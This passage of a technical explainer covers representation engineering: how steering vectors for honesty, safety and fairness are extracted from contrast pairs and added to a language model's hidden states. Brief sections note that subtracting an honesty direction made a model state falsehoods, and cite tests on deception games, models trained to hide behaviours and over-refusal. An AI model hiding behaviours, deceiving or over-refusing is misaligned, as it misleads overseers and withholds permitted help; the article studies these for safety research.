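# Steering language models toward honesty, safety and fairness by editing their hidden states, and the limits of the method

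## What representation engineering changes in a language model

Representation engineering is a group of techniques for controlling a large language model by changing its internal representations, the numbers it computes between receiving a text and producing the next word. In the most common version, a researcher finds a pattern in those numbers that goes with a trait such as honesty, and adds the pattern to them while the model is writing. The output then tends to show more of the trait, and subtracting the pattern tends to make it show less. Activation steering and activation engineering are other names for much the same thing. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 130 papers, over 100 of which had come out within a year.

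Much of the method's appeal is that it leaves the model's weights (the billions of numbers set during training) unchanged, so an operator can turn an edit on for one conversation and off for the next. But a model in public use has to be honest, safe and fair at the same time, and an edit that improves one of these may weaken the others.

### How text becomes hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. It passes these lists through a stack of layers (GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96), then converts the list for the last token into a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

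A hidden state, or activation, is the list of numbers that the model holds for one token at one layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives its length as hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. A list of 1,000 numbers is also a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, so researchers talk about directions and distances inside a model.

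Layers do not overwrite the hidden state. Each one computes something from it and adds the result, and the running total is the residual stream. If h(l) is the hidden state that enters layer l, then

h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) comes from the layer's attention heads and m(l) from a small network that processes each token separately. Attention heads are parallel units that carry information from one token to another. In "The nurse put down the chart because", a head can copy something about "nurse" to the position of "because", where the model has to predict the next word. Without heads, the model would have nothing to go on except the current token. Each head works on a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions.

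This additive design makes steering possible. Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the residual stream until a later layer removes it. The stream does no processing of its own. So when a researcher adds a vector at layer 15, layer 16 receives the sum, with nothing to mark which part came from outside the model.

### Treating a trait as a direction

Adding "honesty" to a hidden state makes sense only if honesty corresponds to a vector. The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that models represent traits and concepts as directions in hidden-state space.

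A two-dimensional example shows how adding one trait's direction to a hidden state affects the readings for that trait and others. Suppose the trait's direction is v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and the hidden state is h = (1, 2). Multiplying the lists entry by entry and summing (the dot product) gives a reading of 2.2 for the trait. Adding 3v changes the hidden state to (2.8, 4.4) and raises the reading by exactly 3, to 5.2. The reading for a second trait whose direction is perpendicular to v, such as (0.8, −0.6), stays at −0.4. If the second direction were not perpendicular, its reading would have changed too.

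The best-known evidence that concepts correspond to directions comes from word vectors built in 2013, before transformers. The difference between "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between "man" and "woman", as if one direction represented gender. However, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that one popular set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on earlier tests but under 30% on a larger, more varied one.

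For transformers, the hypothesis has a strong form (all features are directions) and a weak form (some are). The strong form is false, since researchers have found features with other shapes, such as days of the week lying on a circle. The weak form has plenty of support, but Lee and colleagues object that nothing could refute it, because any counterexample can be treated as one of the features that aren't directions. They want each claim to name a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. To show why, they cite a study of a model that had learned the board game Othello, in which researchers trained linear probes (simple classifiers that take hidden states as input). The probes reached only 62–75% accuracy when classifying pieces as "black" or "white" but 99% when classifying them as "mine" or "yours", so whether the board had a linear representation depended on how the researchers described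 it.

The mathematical arguments for linear structure that Lee and colleagues review apply to a model's last layer. Experiments mostly find that steering works best around the middle layers, and nobody has fully explained the difference.

Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, think the hypothesis matters a lot for steering, because if it failed, changing one attribute could alter others unpredictably. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, say steering needs only approximate linear structure, stable enough that adding a vector has a predictable effect. This weaker requirement seems right, but it means that success with one trait in one model is little evidence that steering will work for another trait or model.

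Even where the hypothesis holds, some directions must overlap if a model stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of 1,000 dimensions, for example, has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a model can store exponentially many features relative to its number of neurons and still read them out linearly. Most of those features' directions then overlap a little.

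### From word arithmetic to a named field

Image researchers were using the same technique by 2016, shifting the internal state of an image generator along a direction that made faces smile. The technique took longer to reach language models. Methods from 2020 and 2022 changed a model's hidden states while leaving its weights fixed, but they needed either a separate classifier for each attribute or a new optimization run for each vector.

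In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) computed steering vectors without optimization. Their method, activation addition, runs the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracts one set of hidden states from the other, and adds the difference to the model's hidden states while it continues an unrelated text. Given the opening "I hate you because", the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Adding a wedding vector to GPT-2-XL at the best layer raised the share of continuations about weddings from about 2% to over 90%.

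Around the same time, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) arrived at a similar idea from a different problem in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They found that a probe on a model's internal activations could tell true answers from false ones with an accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than the rate at which the model gave true answers. So they picked the attention heads where the probes were most accurate and shifted only those heads' outputs, in directions associated with true answers.

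In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named the field and split it into two activities, reading and control. Reading means finding the direction for a concept and using it to monitor the model, for instance as a lie detector. Control means changing the hidden states to change behaviour. When they subtracted their honesty direction from the hidden states of a model that had correctly named Mount Everest as the highest mountain, it answered that the highest mountain was in the United States.

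A direction that accurately detects a concept in a model's hidden states can be useless for steering the model, so a probe's high accuracy is weak evidence that its direction will work as a steering vector. Zou and colleagues compared several ways of finding a direction for utility, meaning how good or bad a situation is for the people in it. Logistic regression, a standard classifier, found the direction that best distinguished good situations from bad ones, but strengthening or suppressing it hardly changed what the model wrote. The classifier had found something in the hidden states that correlated with utility but apparently had little effect on the text the model generated.

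### Weights, prompts and hidden states

Suppose a company wants its assistant to stop flattering customers. It could fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of candid answers. This changes the weights, takes a lot of computing and data, and is hard to undo unless the company trains a small add-on module that it can detach. It could instead put "be candid, even when the answer is unwelcome" in the prompt, which takes almost no extra computing or data, though results can shift with the wording. Or it could leave the weights and prompt alone and add a candour vector to the hidden states. Ostermann and colleagues picture the weights as a landscape that fine-tuning reshapes, while a prompt sets the starting point and steering deflects the path.

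Prompts change a model's hidden states too, since every token feeds into them, but steering might produce states that no prompt does. Turner and colleagues imagine a model that has learned from eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. Prompting might not get eloquent mathematics out of it, because none of its training data was both eloquent and mathematical, whereas an edit might activate the two abilities together. Their experiments on weddings and sentiment do not test this conjecture.

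Researchers often describe steering as training-free. The term is accurate about the weights, which stay fixed, and misleading about nearly everything else.

To steer a model, someone must be able to edit its hidden states while it runs. The developer can do this, and so can anyone with a downloadable model, but a customer who only sends text to a hosted service cannot. Steering also needs a little example data. Activation addition can work with one pair of prompts. Li and colleagues needed at least 40 question-and-answer samples with truth labels, and Zou and colleagues typically used 5 to 128 examples.

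Steering also requires a search for settings. Turner and colleagues tuned the layer and the steering strength, the number that multiplies the vector before it is added. Li and colleagues tuned the strength and the number of heads, and said they had no theoretical argument for the best values. They also trained a probe for every head, so their method involved some training, though not of the language model. The search needs a way to score results, and the settings it finds will suit whatever the score measures.

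Some representation engineering methods do train the model. One method from Zou and colleagues fine-tunes small add-on matrices until the hidden states match a steered target. They offer it because their strongest training-free method more than tripled the computation needed to generate text.

### What counts as honest, safe or fair

In ordinary speech "honest" and "truthful" are near-synonyms. Here they are different targets, and a steering vector can hit one and miss the other. *Truthful AI* (2021) sets out the definitions:

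- A system is honest if it states only what it believes.
- It is truthful if it states only what is true.
- It is undeluded if it believes only what is true.

A model that is honest and has no false beliefs is truthful, but honesty alone doesn't guarantee truthfulness. A model that believes the US poverty rate was 4% in 2020, and says so, is honest but wrong, because the rate was 11.4%. A model is lying if it gives 11.4% when asked neutrally but writes 4% in a press release because the client would like a low figure.

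What a language model "believes" is contentious. As a working definition, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to say otherwise. The benchmark first puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be convenient, then asks it about the same fact several times in neutral terms. If the first statement contradicts the model's consistent neutral answer, it counts as a lie. Evasions don't count as lies, so steering that merely makes a model evasive would raise its honesty score.

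Ren and colleagues found that, across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest (−0.60). They conclude that developers who report truthfulness scores as honesty scores are mostly reporting how accurate their models' beliefs are.

Zou and colleagues use a truthfulness test, TruthfulQA, as evidence about honesty. Its 817 questions invite common misconceptions. On the hardest multiple-choice version, the largest model they tried was right 29.9% of the time under the standard scoring, while scoring the answers with a direction read from its hidden states gave up to 69.8%. They infer that the model often has the right answer internally but gives another, which they call dishonesty. This inference depends on the direction tracking what the model believes. It might instead track some other property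 that correct answers tend to share, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

Researchers in this area measure safety by whether a model refuses harmful requests, including ones phrased to slip past its safeguards, and answers harmless ones. For example, it should refuse to explain how to poison a neighbour's dog but say which houseplants are poisonous to dogs. Refusing the second request because it resembles the first is called exaggerated safety, or over-refusal. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2024) reports that Meta's Llama 2 models, which had strong safeguards, tended to be overly cautious in this way. The refusal rate on harmful requests is not enough to measure safety, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score.

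Fairness is the most loosely defined of the three. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) describes it as equitable treatment across users and groups, and tests it in several ways. One test is whether the model agrees with stereotypes, such as "Girls are not good at math", an example from *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025). Another is whether the model can recognise a stereotype. This is closer to a test of knowledge, since a model could recognise a stereotype and still agree with it. A third is whether the model disparages a group by treating it as worth less than others.

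In the remaining test, which covers contested preferences, a model is asked to choose between socialism and capitalism, and a fair model should stay neutral. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* counts a refusal to answer as neutral. But the question is harmless, so a safety test that penalises over-refusal could mark the same reply as a failure.

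## Extracting a steering vector from contrasting prompts

To build a steering vector for honesty, a researcher needs texts that make a model's hidden states differ in honesty and in as little else as possible. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Write contrast pairs, such as the same question with "Give a truthful answer" in one version and "Give an untruthful answer" in the other.
2. Run the model on both members of every pair.
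3. Choose a token position and a layer.
4. Record the hidden state at that place for each text.
5. Compute one direction from the recorded states.

Published methods differ mostly in the fifth step, but the first step matters at least as much. If the prompts in every pair differ in honesty and also in some other consistent way, no formula can separate the two differences.

### Writing the pairs

Zou and colleagues call their version of the procedure Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), by analogy with brain scanning. It uses one prompt template for concepts that a model can judge in a text, such as truthfulness or risk, and another for functions that a model carries out, such as lying.

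The concept template asks the model to judge a text. It opens with "Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following", gives the text, and ends with "The amount of truthfulness is". The model's judgement would come next, so the hidden state of the last token should contain it. The texts must vary in truthfulness but don't need labels. Zou and colleagues found that directions extracted from descriptions of good and bad situations were much worse at telling the two apart when the template was left out.

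The function template gives a chat model two opposed instructions. For honesty, the first is "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world", and the second is the same with "a dishonest person". The same statement follows each instruction as the model's reply. Here the researchers record the hidden state at every token of the reply, because the model has to follow the instruction each time it produces a token. A reply of 20 tokens yields 20 pairs of hidden states.

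Multiple-choice questions are another common source. Both texts in a pair contain the same question and the same two answers, marked A and B. One text ends with the letter of the answer that shows the trait, and the other ends with the remaining letter.

All these designs keep the two members of a pair as similar as possible. If the honest examples were about geography and the dishonest ones about medicine, much of the vector would reflect the difference in topic. In a matched pair, both examples share a topic, so it cancels in the subtraction. Wehner and colleagues prefer matched pairs for this reason, though such pairs are hard to obtain for some traits.

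Activation addition can take its vector from a single pair, but Wehner and colleagues report that larger sets give better vectors. A simple model shows what the extra examples buy. Suppose the hidden states in pair i differ by

dᵢ = s + c + eᵢ

where s is the shift due to the trait, c is any other difference that all the pairs share, and eᵢ is whatever happens to differ in this pair alone. Averaging over N independent pairs shrinks the accidental part to about 1/√N of its size in one pair, which is 45% for 5 pairs and 9% for 128, the two ends of LAT's usual range. It leaves c untouched. If every honest example is longer than its partner, a thousand more such pairs will give a very precise estimate of honesty plus length.

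### Choosing a token and a layer

A text of 30 tokens passing through 32 layers produces 960 hidden states, and most of them are poor choices for extracting an honesty vector. For concepts, Zou and colleagues read the hidden state at the last token by default. They also tried reading it at a token from the word that names the concept, and in one experiment this was far less affected by suggested answers. They added a remark to each prompt suggesting a randomly chosen answer, then used a truthfulness direction to pick answers on TruthfulQA. With a Llama 2 model of 7 billion parameters, the remark cut accuracy from 53.9% to 37.9% when they read the last token, but only from 52.4% to 51.8% when they read a token in the middle of "truthfulness". Most of this advantage disappeared in the 70-billion-parameter model.

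To choose a layer, researchers usually compute a vector at many layers and keep the one that works best on examples they have set aside. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares five steering methods, tested every second layer between 25% and 80% of the way through the model. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) also compared four places within each layer of a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. The residual stream at the end of the layer tended to work best, and its performance peaked around layer 13 of 32.

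### Three formulas for the direction

Let h⁺ᵢ and h⁻ᵢ be the hidden states for the truthful and untruthful members of pair i, so that dᵢ = h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ. The simplest method, the difference of means, averages these differences:

v = (1/N) Σ dᵢ

Subtracting the average untruthful state from the average truthful one gives the same result, so the formula also works for unpaired texts. Im and Li prove that no other fixed vector brings the untruthful states closer to their truthful partners, measured by average squared distance. The average of ‖dᵢ − v‖² has gradient 2(v − d̄), where d̄ is the mean difference, and this is zero only when v = d̄. This theorem about distances between hidden states doesn't imply that the model will write more truthful text.

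Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the direction along which the differences vary most. In its ordinary form it subtracts the mean first:

v = the unit vector that maximises Σ (v · (dᵢ − d̄))²

Subtracting the mean difference d̄ removes the shift that all the pairs share, which is what the researcher wants to find. Im and Li point out that if every pair differed by exactly the same vector, the differences would have no variance and PCA could not identify a direction.

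Zou and colleagues multiply every other difference by −1, so that PCA receives (−1)ⁱdᵢ. They probably do this so that the shared shift roughly cancels in the mean. Subtracting the mean then removes little of the shift, and PCA treats it as variation. In Im and Li's ideal case, with an even number of pairs, this recovers the shared vector up to its sign and length. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, has a variant that subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members. This leaves dᵢ/2 and −dᵢ/2, which cancel exactly.

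PCA finds an axis but doesn't identify which end represents honesty. *EasySteer* chooses the end by checking which group has the higher average reading, while Siu and colleagues choose the end that matches the majority of pairs. LAT is unsupervised in the sense that it finds the axis without labels, but it needs a few labels to choose the end.

PCA can go wrong even when the shared shift survives. Suppose three pairs give the differences (1, 3), (1, −3) and (1, 0). The shared shift is the move of 1 along the first axis, and the second axis is nuisance variation, perhaps in how formal the two texts are. The mean difference is (1, 0), which matches the shared shift.

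PCA without centring is the version most favourable to the shared shift. The sum of squares is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 along the first axis and 9 + 9 + 0 = 18 along the second. The cross-products cancel, so the first principal component is (0, 1), the nuisance axis. Centring removes all variation along the first axis. Zou and colleagues also scale each difference to length 1, which changes the uncentred sums to 1.2 and 1.8 but leaves the first component the same.

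Without steering, the average squared distance from the untruthful states to their truthful partners is 7. Adding (1, 0) to the untruthful states lowers it to 6, and adding (0, 1) raises it to 8. PCA is therefore reliable only when the trait varies more across the pairs than anything else does, and whoever writes the pairs has to ensure this.

The difference of means also misses differences in spread. If honest states lay at −3 and 3 along some axis and dishonest ones at −1 and 1, both averages would be zero, and so would their difference. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) argue in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* that real traits do differ in spread as well as in average. They propose computing the difference after a nonlinear transformation that makes such patterns visible.

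The third method trains a probe. Logistic regression estimates the probability that a hidden state h came from a truthful text as

P(truthful | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

and training adjusts w and b until the estimates fit the labels. The direction is w divided by its length. If training starts from w = 0 with equally many examples of each kind, the first step goes exactly along the difference of means, because every state starts with a probability of one half. Later steps can turn w away from it.

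The classifier's direction can differ from the difference of means because a classifier gives heavy weight to small differences that are very reliable. Suppose truthful states exceed untruthful ones by 1 on the first axis and by 0.1 on the second, while the variance within each group is 1 on the first axis and 0.01 on the second. For bell-shaped groups, the best linear classifier divides each difference by its variance, which gives (1, 10). The difference of means is (1, 0.1). Steering with the classifier's direction would mostly push the hidden state along the second axis, where the two groups hardly differ. The two directions agree when the groups are equally spread out in every direction.

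A probe also doesn't determine how long the vector should be. Im and Li found that the scaling rule from inference-time intervention, which uses the standard deviation along the direction, made the vector much too short. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) multiply the unit direction by the gap between the two groups' average readings, so a steering strength of 1 moves a state by that gap. Their probe direction was close to the difference of means at every layer for both traits they studied.

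Im and Li compared the methods on multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, and the difference of means was the most accurate on all seven. On refusal, the steered model picked the target answer 90% of the time with the difference of means, 80% with the probe and 64% with PCA. On wealth-seeking, the figures were 62%, 54% and 56%. In free-form answers, the probe performed best on three of the seven behaviours.

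The comparison may be somewhat unfair to PCA. Their formula has no alternating signs, and their PCA vectors had length 1 with a multiplier of at most 3, so the change to the hidden states may have been too small. But when they plotted the hidden states for one behaviour, willingness to accept correction, the PCA direction did not separate the two groups, a problem that a longer vector would not have fixed.

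Their theorem is also limited to moving states that lack the trait, and this limit showed up in the results. On questions where the unsteered model already favoured the target answer, steering with the difference of means lowered that answer's probability for all seven behaviours, by 34 percentage points for refusal.

### Contrast vectors

All three formulas produce a single vector that pushes in the same direction whatever the user asks. Zou and colleagues thought this might limit control, so they also tried a contrast vector, which they recomputed for every input. They ran the model on the user's question twice, once with an instruction to be truthful and once with an instruction to be untruthful, and subtracted one set of hidden states from the other. They then added a fraction of the difference, a quarter in their truthfulness experiments, to the hidden states of the run that produced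 the answer.

They edited every third layer, starting about a quarter of the way up the model. A change at layer 8 alters the hidden states at layer 11, so a vector computed beforehand for layer 11 no longer fits them. They therefore worked upwards, editing the earliest layer first and computing each later vector only after making the edits below it.

The contrast vector clearly outperformed the same paper's fixed vectors on TruthfulQA. But it needs two model runs in addition to the one that produces the answer, which more than triples the computation. That is a large increase for a method that is attractive partly because it needs little computation, and most later work uses fixed vectors.

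### Reading a trait and controlling it

Zou and colleagues propose four tests for a direction, borrowing the logic of the last two from neuroscience and genetics:

- **Correlation.** Use the direction to classify new texts. High accuracy shows that it goes along with the trait.
- **Manipulation.** Strengthen or suppress the direction and see whether the output changes. If it does, the direction has a causal effect.
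- **Termination.** Remove the direction from the hidden states and measure how much worse the model does, as in a study of brain lesions. A drop suggests that the model needs it.
- **Recovery.** Remove the trait completely, put the direction back, and see how much of the performance returns. This tests whether the direction is sufficient.

They ran the first three in their utility experiment, using a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and pairs of scenarios in which one was better than the other. The five candidate directions came from PCA, logistic regression, the difference of means, the difference between the centres of two automatically found clusters, and the difference between the hidden states for "Love" and "Hate".

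For the manipulation test, they cut 250 scenarios off midway and had the model continue each one for 40 tokens, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted. A separate sentiment classifier then checked whether the continuation with the direction added was more positive. For the termination test, they removed the direction and measured how much accuracy fell.

Logistic regression classified best but barely steered the model. The "Love" minus "Hate" direction classified well and changed the text effectively, but removing it caused no noticeable loss, so the model apparently had other ways to represent utility. PCA and clustering had a clear effect in all three tests, and the difference of means did best overall.

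The manipulation test is flawed because it uses sentiment as a stand-in for utility. A direction that only made the wording more cheerful would pass, and "Love" minus "Hate" may well be one. This flaw doesn't explain logistic regression's poor result, because its direction barely changed even the sentiment. Logistic regression may have favoured small, reliable differences, like the classifier in the earlier example.

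*SwordBench* (2026) similarly found that in image models, methods based on simple statistics often steered better than others on its simpler image sets, despite lower detection scores. Some probe directions do steer well, as the results of Im and Li and of Herbster and colleagues show, but others hardly steer at all. How well a direction detects a concept and how well it steers the model therefore need separate tests.

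Manipulation tests also need a control, because a large enough push in any direction will change what a model writes. *Steering Awareness* (2025), which compares nine ways of extracting a vector, includes a random direction scaled to the same length as the difference-of-means vector. If the random direction produces the same effect, that effect is not evidence about the trait.

### What else a contrast pair can capture

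A direction can pass both kinds of test and still represent something other than the trait. Zou and colleagues built an immorality detector that activated on the words "use the gun" even in harmless text, presumably because guns and wrongdoing often appear together. Their lie detector also activated when the model discussed what might happen if someone lied. In both cases, the direction seems to have captured a topic along with the behaviour.

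The steering vector can also reflect the wording of the examples, especially when there are few of them. Since a hidden state has thousands of dimensions, a handful of texts will share some superficial feature. Zou and colleagues report that a small fraction of their runs did much worse than average because PCA had picked up such a feature. With examples drawn at random from a science exam, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on TruthfulQA had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points over 15 runs.

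If the honest answer in multiple-choice pairs is always A, the vector will partly represent the letter A. The standard remedy is to randomise the order of the answers. Siu and colleagues do this, but their results suggest that it may not be enough. They used a search to choose the steering strength, between −3 and 3, for vectors meant to stop models agreeing with toxic statements about demographic groups. Although the vectors were extracted in the same way, the search chose 2 for one model, −2 for another and −3 for a third, so the vector had to be added in the first model and subtracted in the other two. Each choice was based on about 180 examples, so some of this could be noise, but the signs should have agreed if all three vectors had represented the same trait.

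Siu and colleagues also screen out vectors with broad side effects. They test each candidate on ordinary, unrelated instructions and discard it if it shifts the next-token probabilities by more than a set amount. For one combination of model and method, no refusal vector passed. This filter can't catch a confound that matters only on the kind of prompt the vector is meant for.

The most awkward confound for honesty vectors is the instruction to lie. In the honesty pairs of Zou and colleagues, the same true statement follows the instruction in both versions, so the hidden states can differ only because of the instruction. The resulting direction might therefore represent a request for dishonesty rather than dishonesty itself. It classified over 90% of new examples correctly, but these contained the same instructions. The researchers also tried it on scenarios where the model had a motive to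 lie but no instruction to do so, such as deciding what to tell the police after killing someone. The signal for dishonesty was visibly stronger when the model lied. This is better evidence that the direction represents dishonesty, but it rests on a few illustrations.

Herbster and colleagues deal with the problem differently, using 50 training scenarios. Each scenario tells the model that it made a particular mistake in an earlier session, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and then has the affected user ask about it. Each has two prompts, which differ only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. The model writes its own answer to each prompt, so the deflecting answers are actually dishonest, with omissions counted as dishonesty. The researchers then train a probe on the hidden states averaged over each whole answer.

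Because the model writes both answers in this design, they differ in wording and content as well as in honesty. The fixed statements of Zou and colleagues avoid this confound by holding the text constant, but then the model doesn't lie. No single set of pairs removes both confounds, because the text has to change for the model to lie.

What researchers can do is test the vector where the confound is absent. Herbster and colleagues applied theirs in four settings unlike the training scenarios:

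- the MASK benchmark
- the game Among Us, in which some players have to deceive the others
- AuditBench, a set of models that other researchers had trained to hide particular behaviours
- a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of bad examples

The vector made the models more honest in all four cases. In the last two, the dishonesty came from training, so the vector should have had little effect if it represented only obedience to an instruction to lie.

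Another confound could still explain part of this. Every training scenario asks the model to admit a mistake, so the vector might represent a readiness to confess. That readiness alone would raise the score on AuditBench, where success means getting a model to admit what it hides. It would explain much less of the improvement on MASK, where most of the lies are unrelated to the model's own mistakes.

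## Applying the vector while the model generates text

To apply a steering vector, a programmer attaches a small function to one layer of the model. The function edits each hidden state that leaves the layer. It usually adds the vector, but there are several other possible edits, and they differ most in what they do to a hidden state that already shows the trait.

### Six ways to edit a hidden state

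Let h be the hidden state, v a direction of length 1, and ρ = h · v the hidden state's reading for the trait. The table uses v = (0, 1), so the second number in h is the reading and the first stands for everything else in the hidden state. The table applies six edits to (3, −1), which lacks the trait, and to (3, 2), which already has it. In the last row, w is the direction of length 1 along the part of h perpendicular to v.

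| Edit | New hidden state | (3, −1) becomes | (3, 2) becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add the vector, α = 2 | h + αv | (3, 1) | (3, 4) |
| Project the direction out | h − ρv | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Amplify the sign already present, α = 2 | h + α sign(ρ)v | (3, −3) | (3, 4) |
| Set the reading to a target, s = 1.5 | h + (s − ρ)v | (3, 1.5) | (3, 1.5) |
| Mirror across a threshold, m = 0 | h + 2(m − ρ)v | (3, 1) | (3, −2) |
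| Rotate to a chosen angle, γ = 0.5 | ‖h‖(γv + √(1 − γ²)w) | (2.74, 1.58) | (3.12, 1.80) |

Zou and colleagues use the first three. Addition moves (3, 2) to (3, 4) even though that state did not need the change. Projection erases the trait's reading, whether positive or negative. (If v does not have length 1, the formula is h − (h·v/‖v‖²)v.) The third edit is useful when the model should react more strongly to something it has already detected. If v represents harmfulness, the edit makes harmful requests look more harmful to the model and harmless ones more harmless. Zou and colleagues used it to help a chat model refuse harmful requests.

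Applied to every token, the target and mirror edits would do damage. The target edit lowers the reading of (3, 2) from 2 to 1.5, and the mirror edit reverses it. Herbster and colleagues therefore apply them only to tokens whose reading falls below a threshold m, the reading at which their probe gives even odds that a text is honest:

- **Target rule:** if ρ < m, replace h with h + (s − ρ)v. Otherwise leave h alone.
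- **Mirror rule:** if ρ < m, replace h with h + 2α(m − ρ)v. Otherwise leave h alone.

With m = 0, both rules leave (3, 2) unchanged, but they treat borderline tokens differently. With s = 1.5 and α = 1, the target rule moves a reading of −0.1 to 1.5, while the mirror rule moves it only to 0.1. The mirror rule makes large changes only to tokens far below the threshold.

The target is s = μ + ασ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the readings for honest training answers. The best α for honesty was 36. It is this large because Herbster and colleagues computed σ from hidden states averaged over whole answers, which vary much less than the hidden states of single tokens.

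A threshold leaves ordinary text unchanged only if the text's readings are above it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the researchers' 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 82.2% without steering. Honesty steering by plain addition lowered the score by about 13 points, and the mirror rule lowered it by about 3. The target rule lowered it by 16, because many neutral tokens had readings below the honesty threshold and the rule pushed them up to the target. When used to steer the model toward compassion, the target rule lowered the score by only 4 points.

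Another problem with addition is that the right α depends on how long the hidden states are. Adding 2v to (3, −1) turns it noticeably, but adding 2v to (300, −1) hardly turns it. *Angular Steering* (2025) proposes rotating the state instead, which means choosing the angle directly and keeping the length fixed. Transformers rescale each hidden state to a standard length before a layer processes it, so direction should matter more than length. If the length stays fixed, addition and projection become special cases of rotation. Addition turns the state toward v by less than 180 degrees, and projection turns it until it is at 90 degrees to v.

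*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) tested this reasoning on seven models, using datasets for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. The trait does seem to be in the direction of the hidden state, since probes that received only the direction did about as well as probes that received the whole state, while probes that received only the length did little better than chance.

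But when the rotation was strong, lengthening the hidden states worked better than keeping their length fixed. At γ = 0.7, lengthening them by 20% gave the lowest perplexity in every test. (Perplexity rises as a model gives lower probability to the words that actually come next in ordinary text.) Modest lengthening cut perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 and barely changed the trait. Since 20% was the largest increase tested, the best value may be higher.

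They suggest that a strong rotation shrinks the rest of the hidden state too much. At γ = 0.7, the part perpendicular to v falls to √(1 − 0.49), or 71%, of the state's original length. Lengthening the state by 20% raises this to 86%. Addition avoids the problem because it doesn't change the perpendicular part, which stays at 3 in the table's first row.

### Choosing the layer and the tokens

Herbster and colleagues tried every layer of two models. The best layers were 29–40% of the way through the 80-layer Llama model but halfway through a 64-layer Qwen model, so a setting can't simply be copied from one model to another. Middle layers may work best because early layers haven't yet computed the trait, while after a late layer the model has little processing left to use it.

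Searching for the layer is expensive because the best strength has to be found at the same time. In *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a full search covered 22 layers and five strengths, which meant 110 steered runs for each behaviour in each model. The same paper offers a shortcut. At each layer, take the training examples' readings along the steering vector and compute

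d′ = (gap between the two groups' average readings) / (their pooled standard deviation)

Ranking layers by d′ needs no extra runs, because it uses the hidden states that produced the vector. Testing only the three layers with the highest d′ took 15 runs and recovered a median of 97% of the best possible improvement on multiple-choice questions. On free-form answers, the median was 90–100%, depending on which tokens the researchers used to build the vector. This shortcut recovered less in some cases. For hallucination in one model, it raised accuracy from 32% to 76%, while the full search raised it to 96%.

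This is consistent with the earlier finding that a direction can detect a trait well but steer it badly. That finding came from comparing different formulas for the direction, whereas Hundia and colleagues use one formula, the difference of means, and compare layers.

The residual stream carries an added vector forward, so adding the same vector at ten layers puts roughly ten times as much of it into the stream. The strength at each layer therefore has to be reduced. Edits at early layers can also make the vectors used at later layers fit less well, as with contrast vectors. One solution is to train the edits at all layers together, as Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) do in *Steer Like the LLM*.

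The choice of tokens can matter as much as the choice of layer. Herbster and colleagues used a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) to tell their Llama model to deflect questions about its mistakes, then added the honesty vector. Another language model scored the answers for honesty from 0 to 100. The score was 24 without steering, 38 when they edited only the answer's tokens, and 75 when they edited the prompt's tokens too. For compassion, the corresponding scores were 25, 62 and 78.

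Editing the prompt's hidden states may work better because it weakens the bad instruction before the answer begins. If so, editing only the answer should be at less of a disadvantage when the unwanted behaviour doesn't come from the prompt. Editing only the answer produces slightly more fluent text, with a coherence score of 91 against 89 in the honesty test.

Constant addition also treats every token within the answer alike, and prompting doesn't. Heyman and Vandeputte ran a model on the same answers with and without an instruction to be sycophantic, then subtracted one set of hidden states from the other. The instruction had changed some tokens' hidden states a lot and others' hardly at all. They imitated this pattern by making the strength depend on the hidden state:

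h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · v

Here w, b and v are learned, and w is a different vector from the one in the table. In one version, they are trained to make the steered hidden states resemble those that the instruction produces. This worked better than existing steering methods on three benchmarks, especially when only coherent answers were counted, but it requires a training step for each trait.

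### What happens as the strength rises

At low steering strength, the text barely changes. At moderate strength, the trait appears and the text stays fluent. At higher strength, the model starts repeating itself and eventually produces nonsense. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives this pattern mathematically for difference-of-means vectors. The proofs use a simplified model in which every token belongs to exactly one concept and training has fitted the data perfectly. The paper also checks the predictions on eleven real models.

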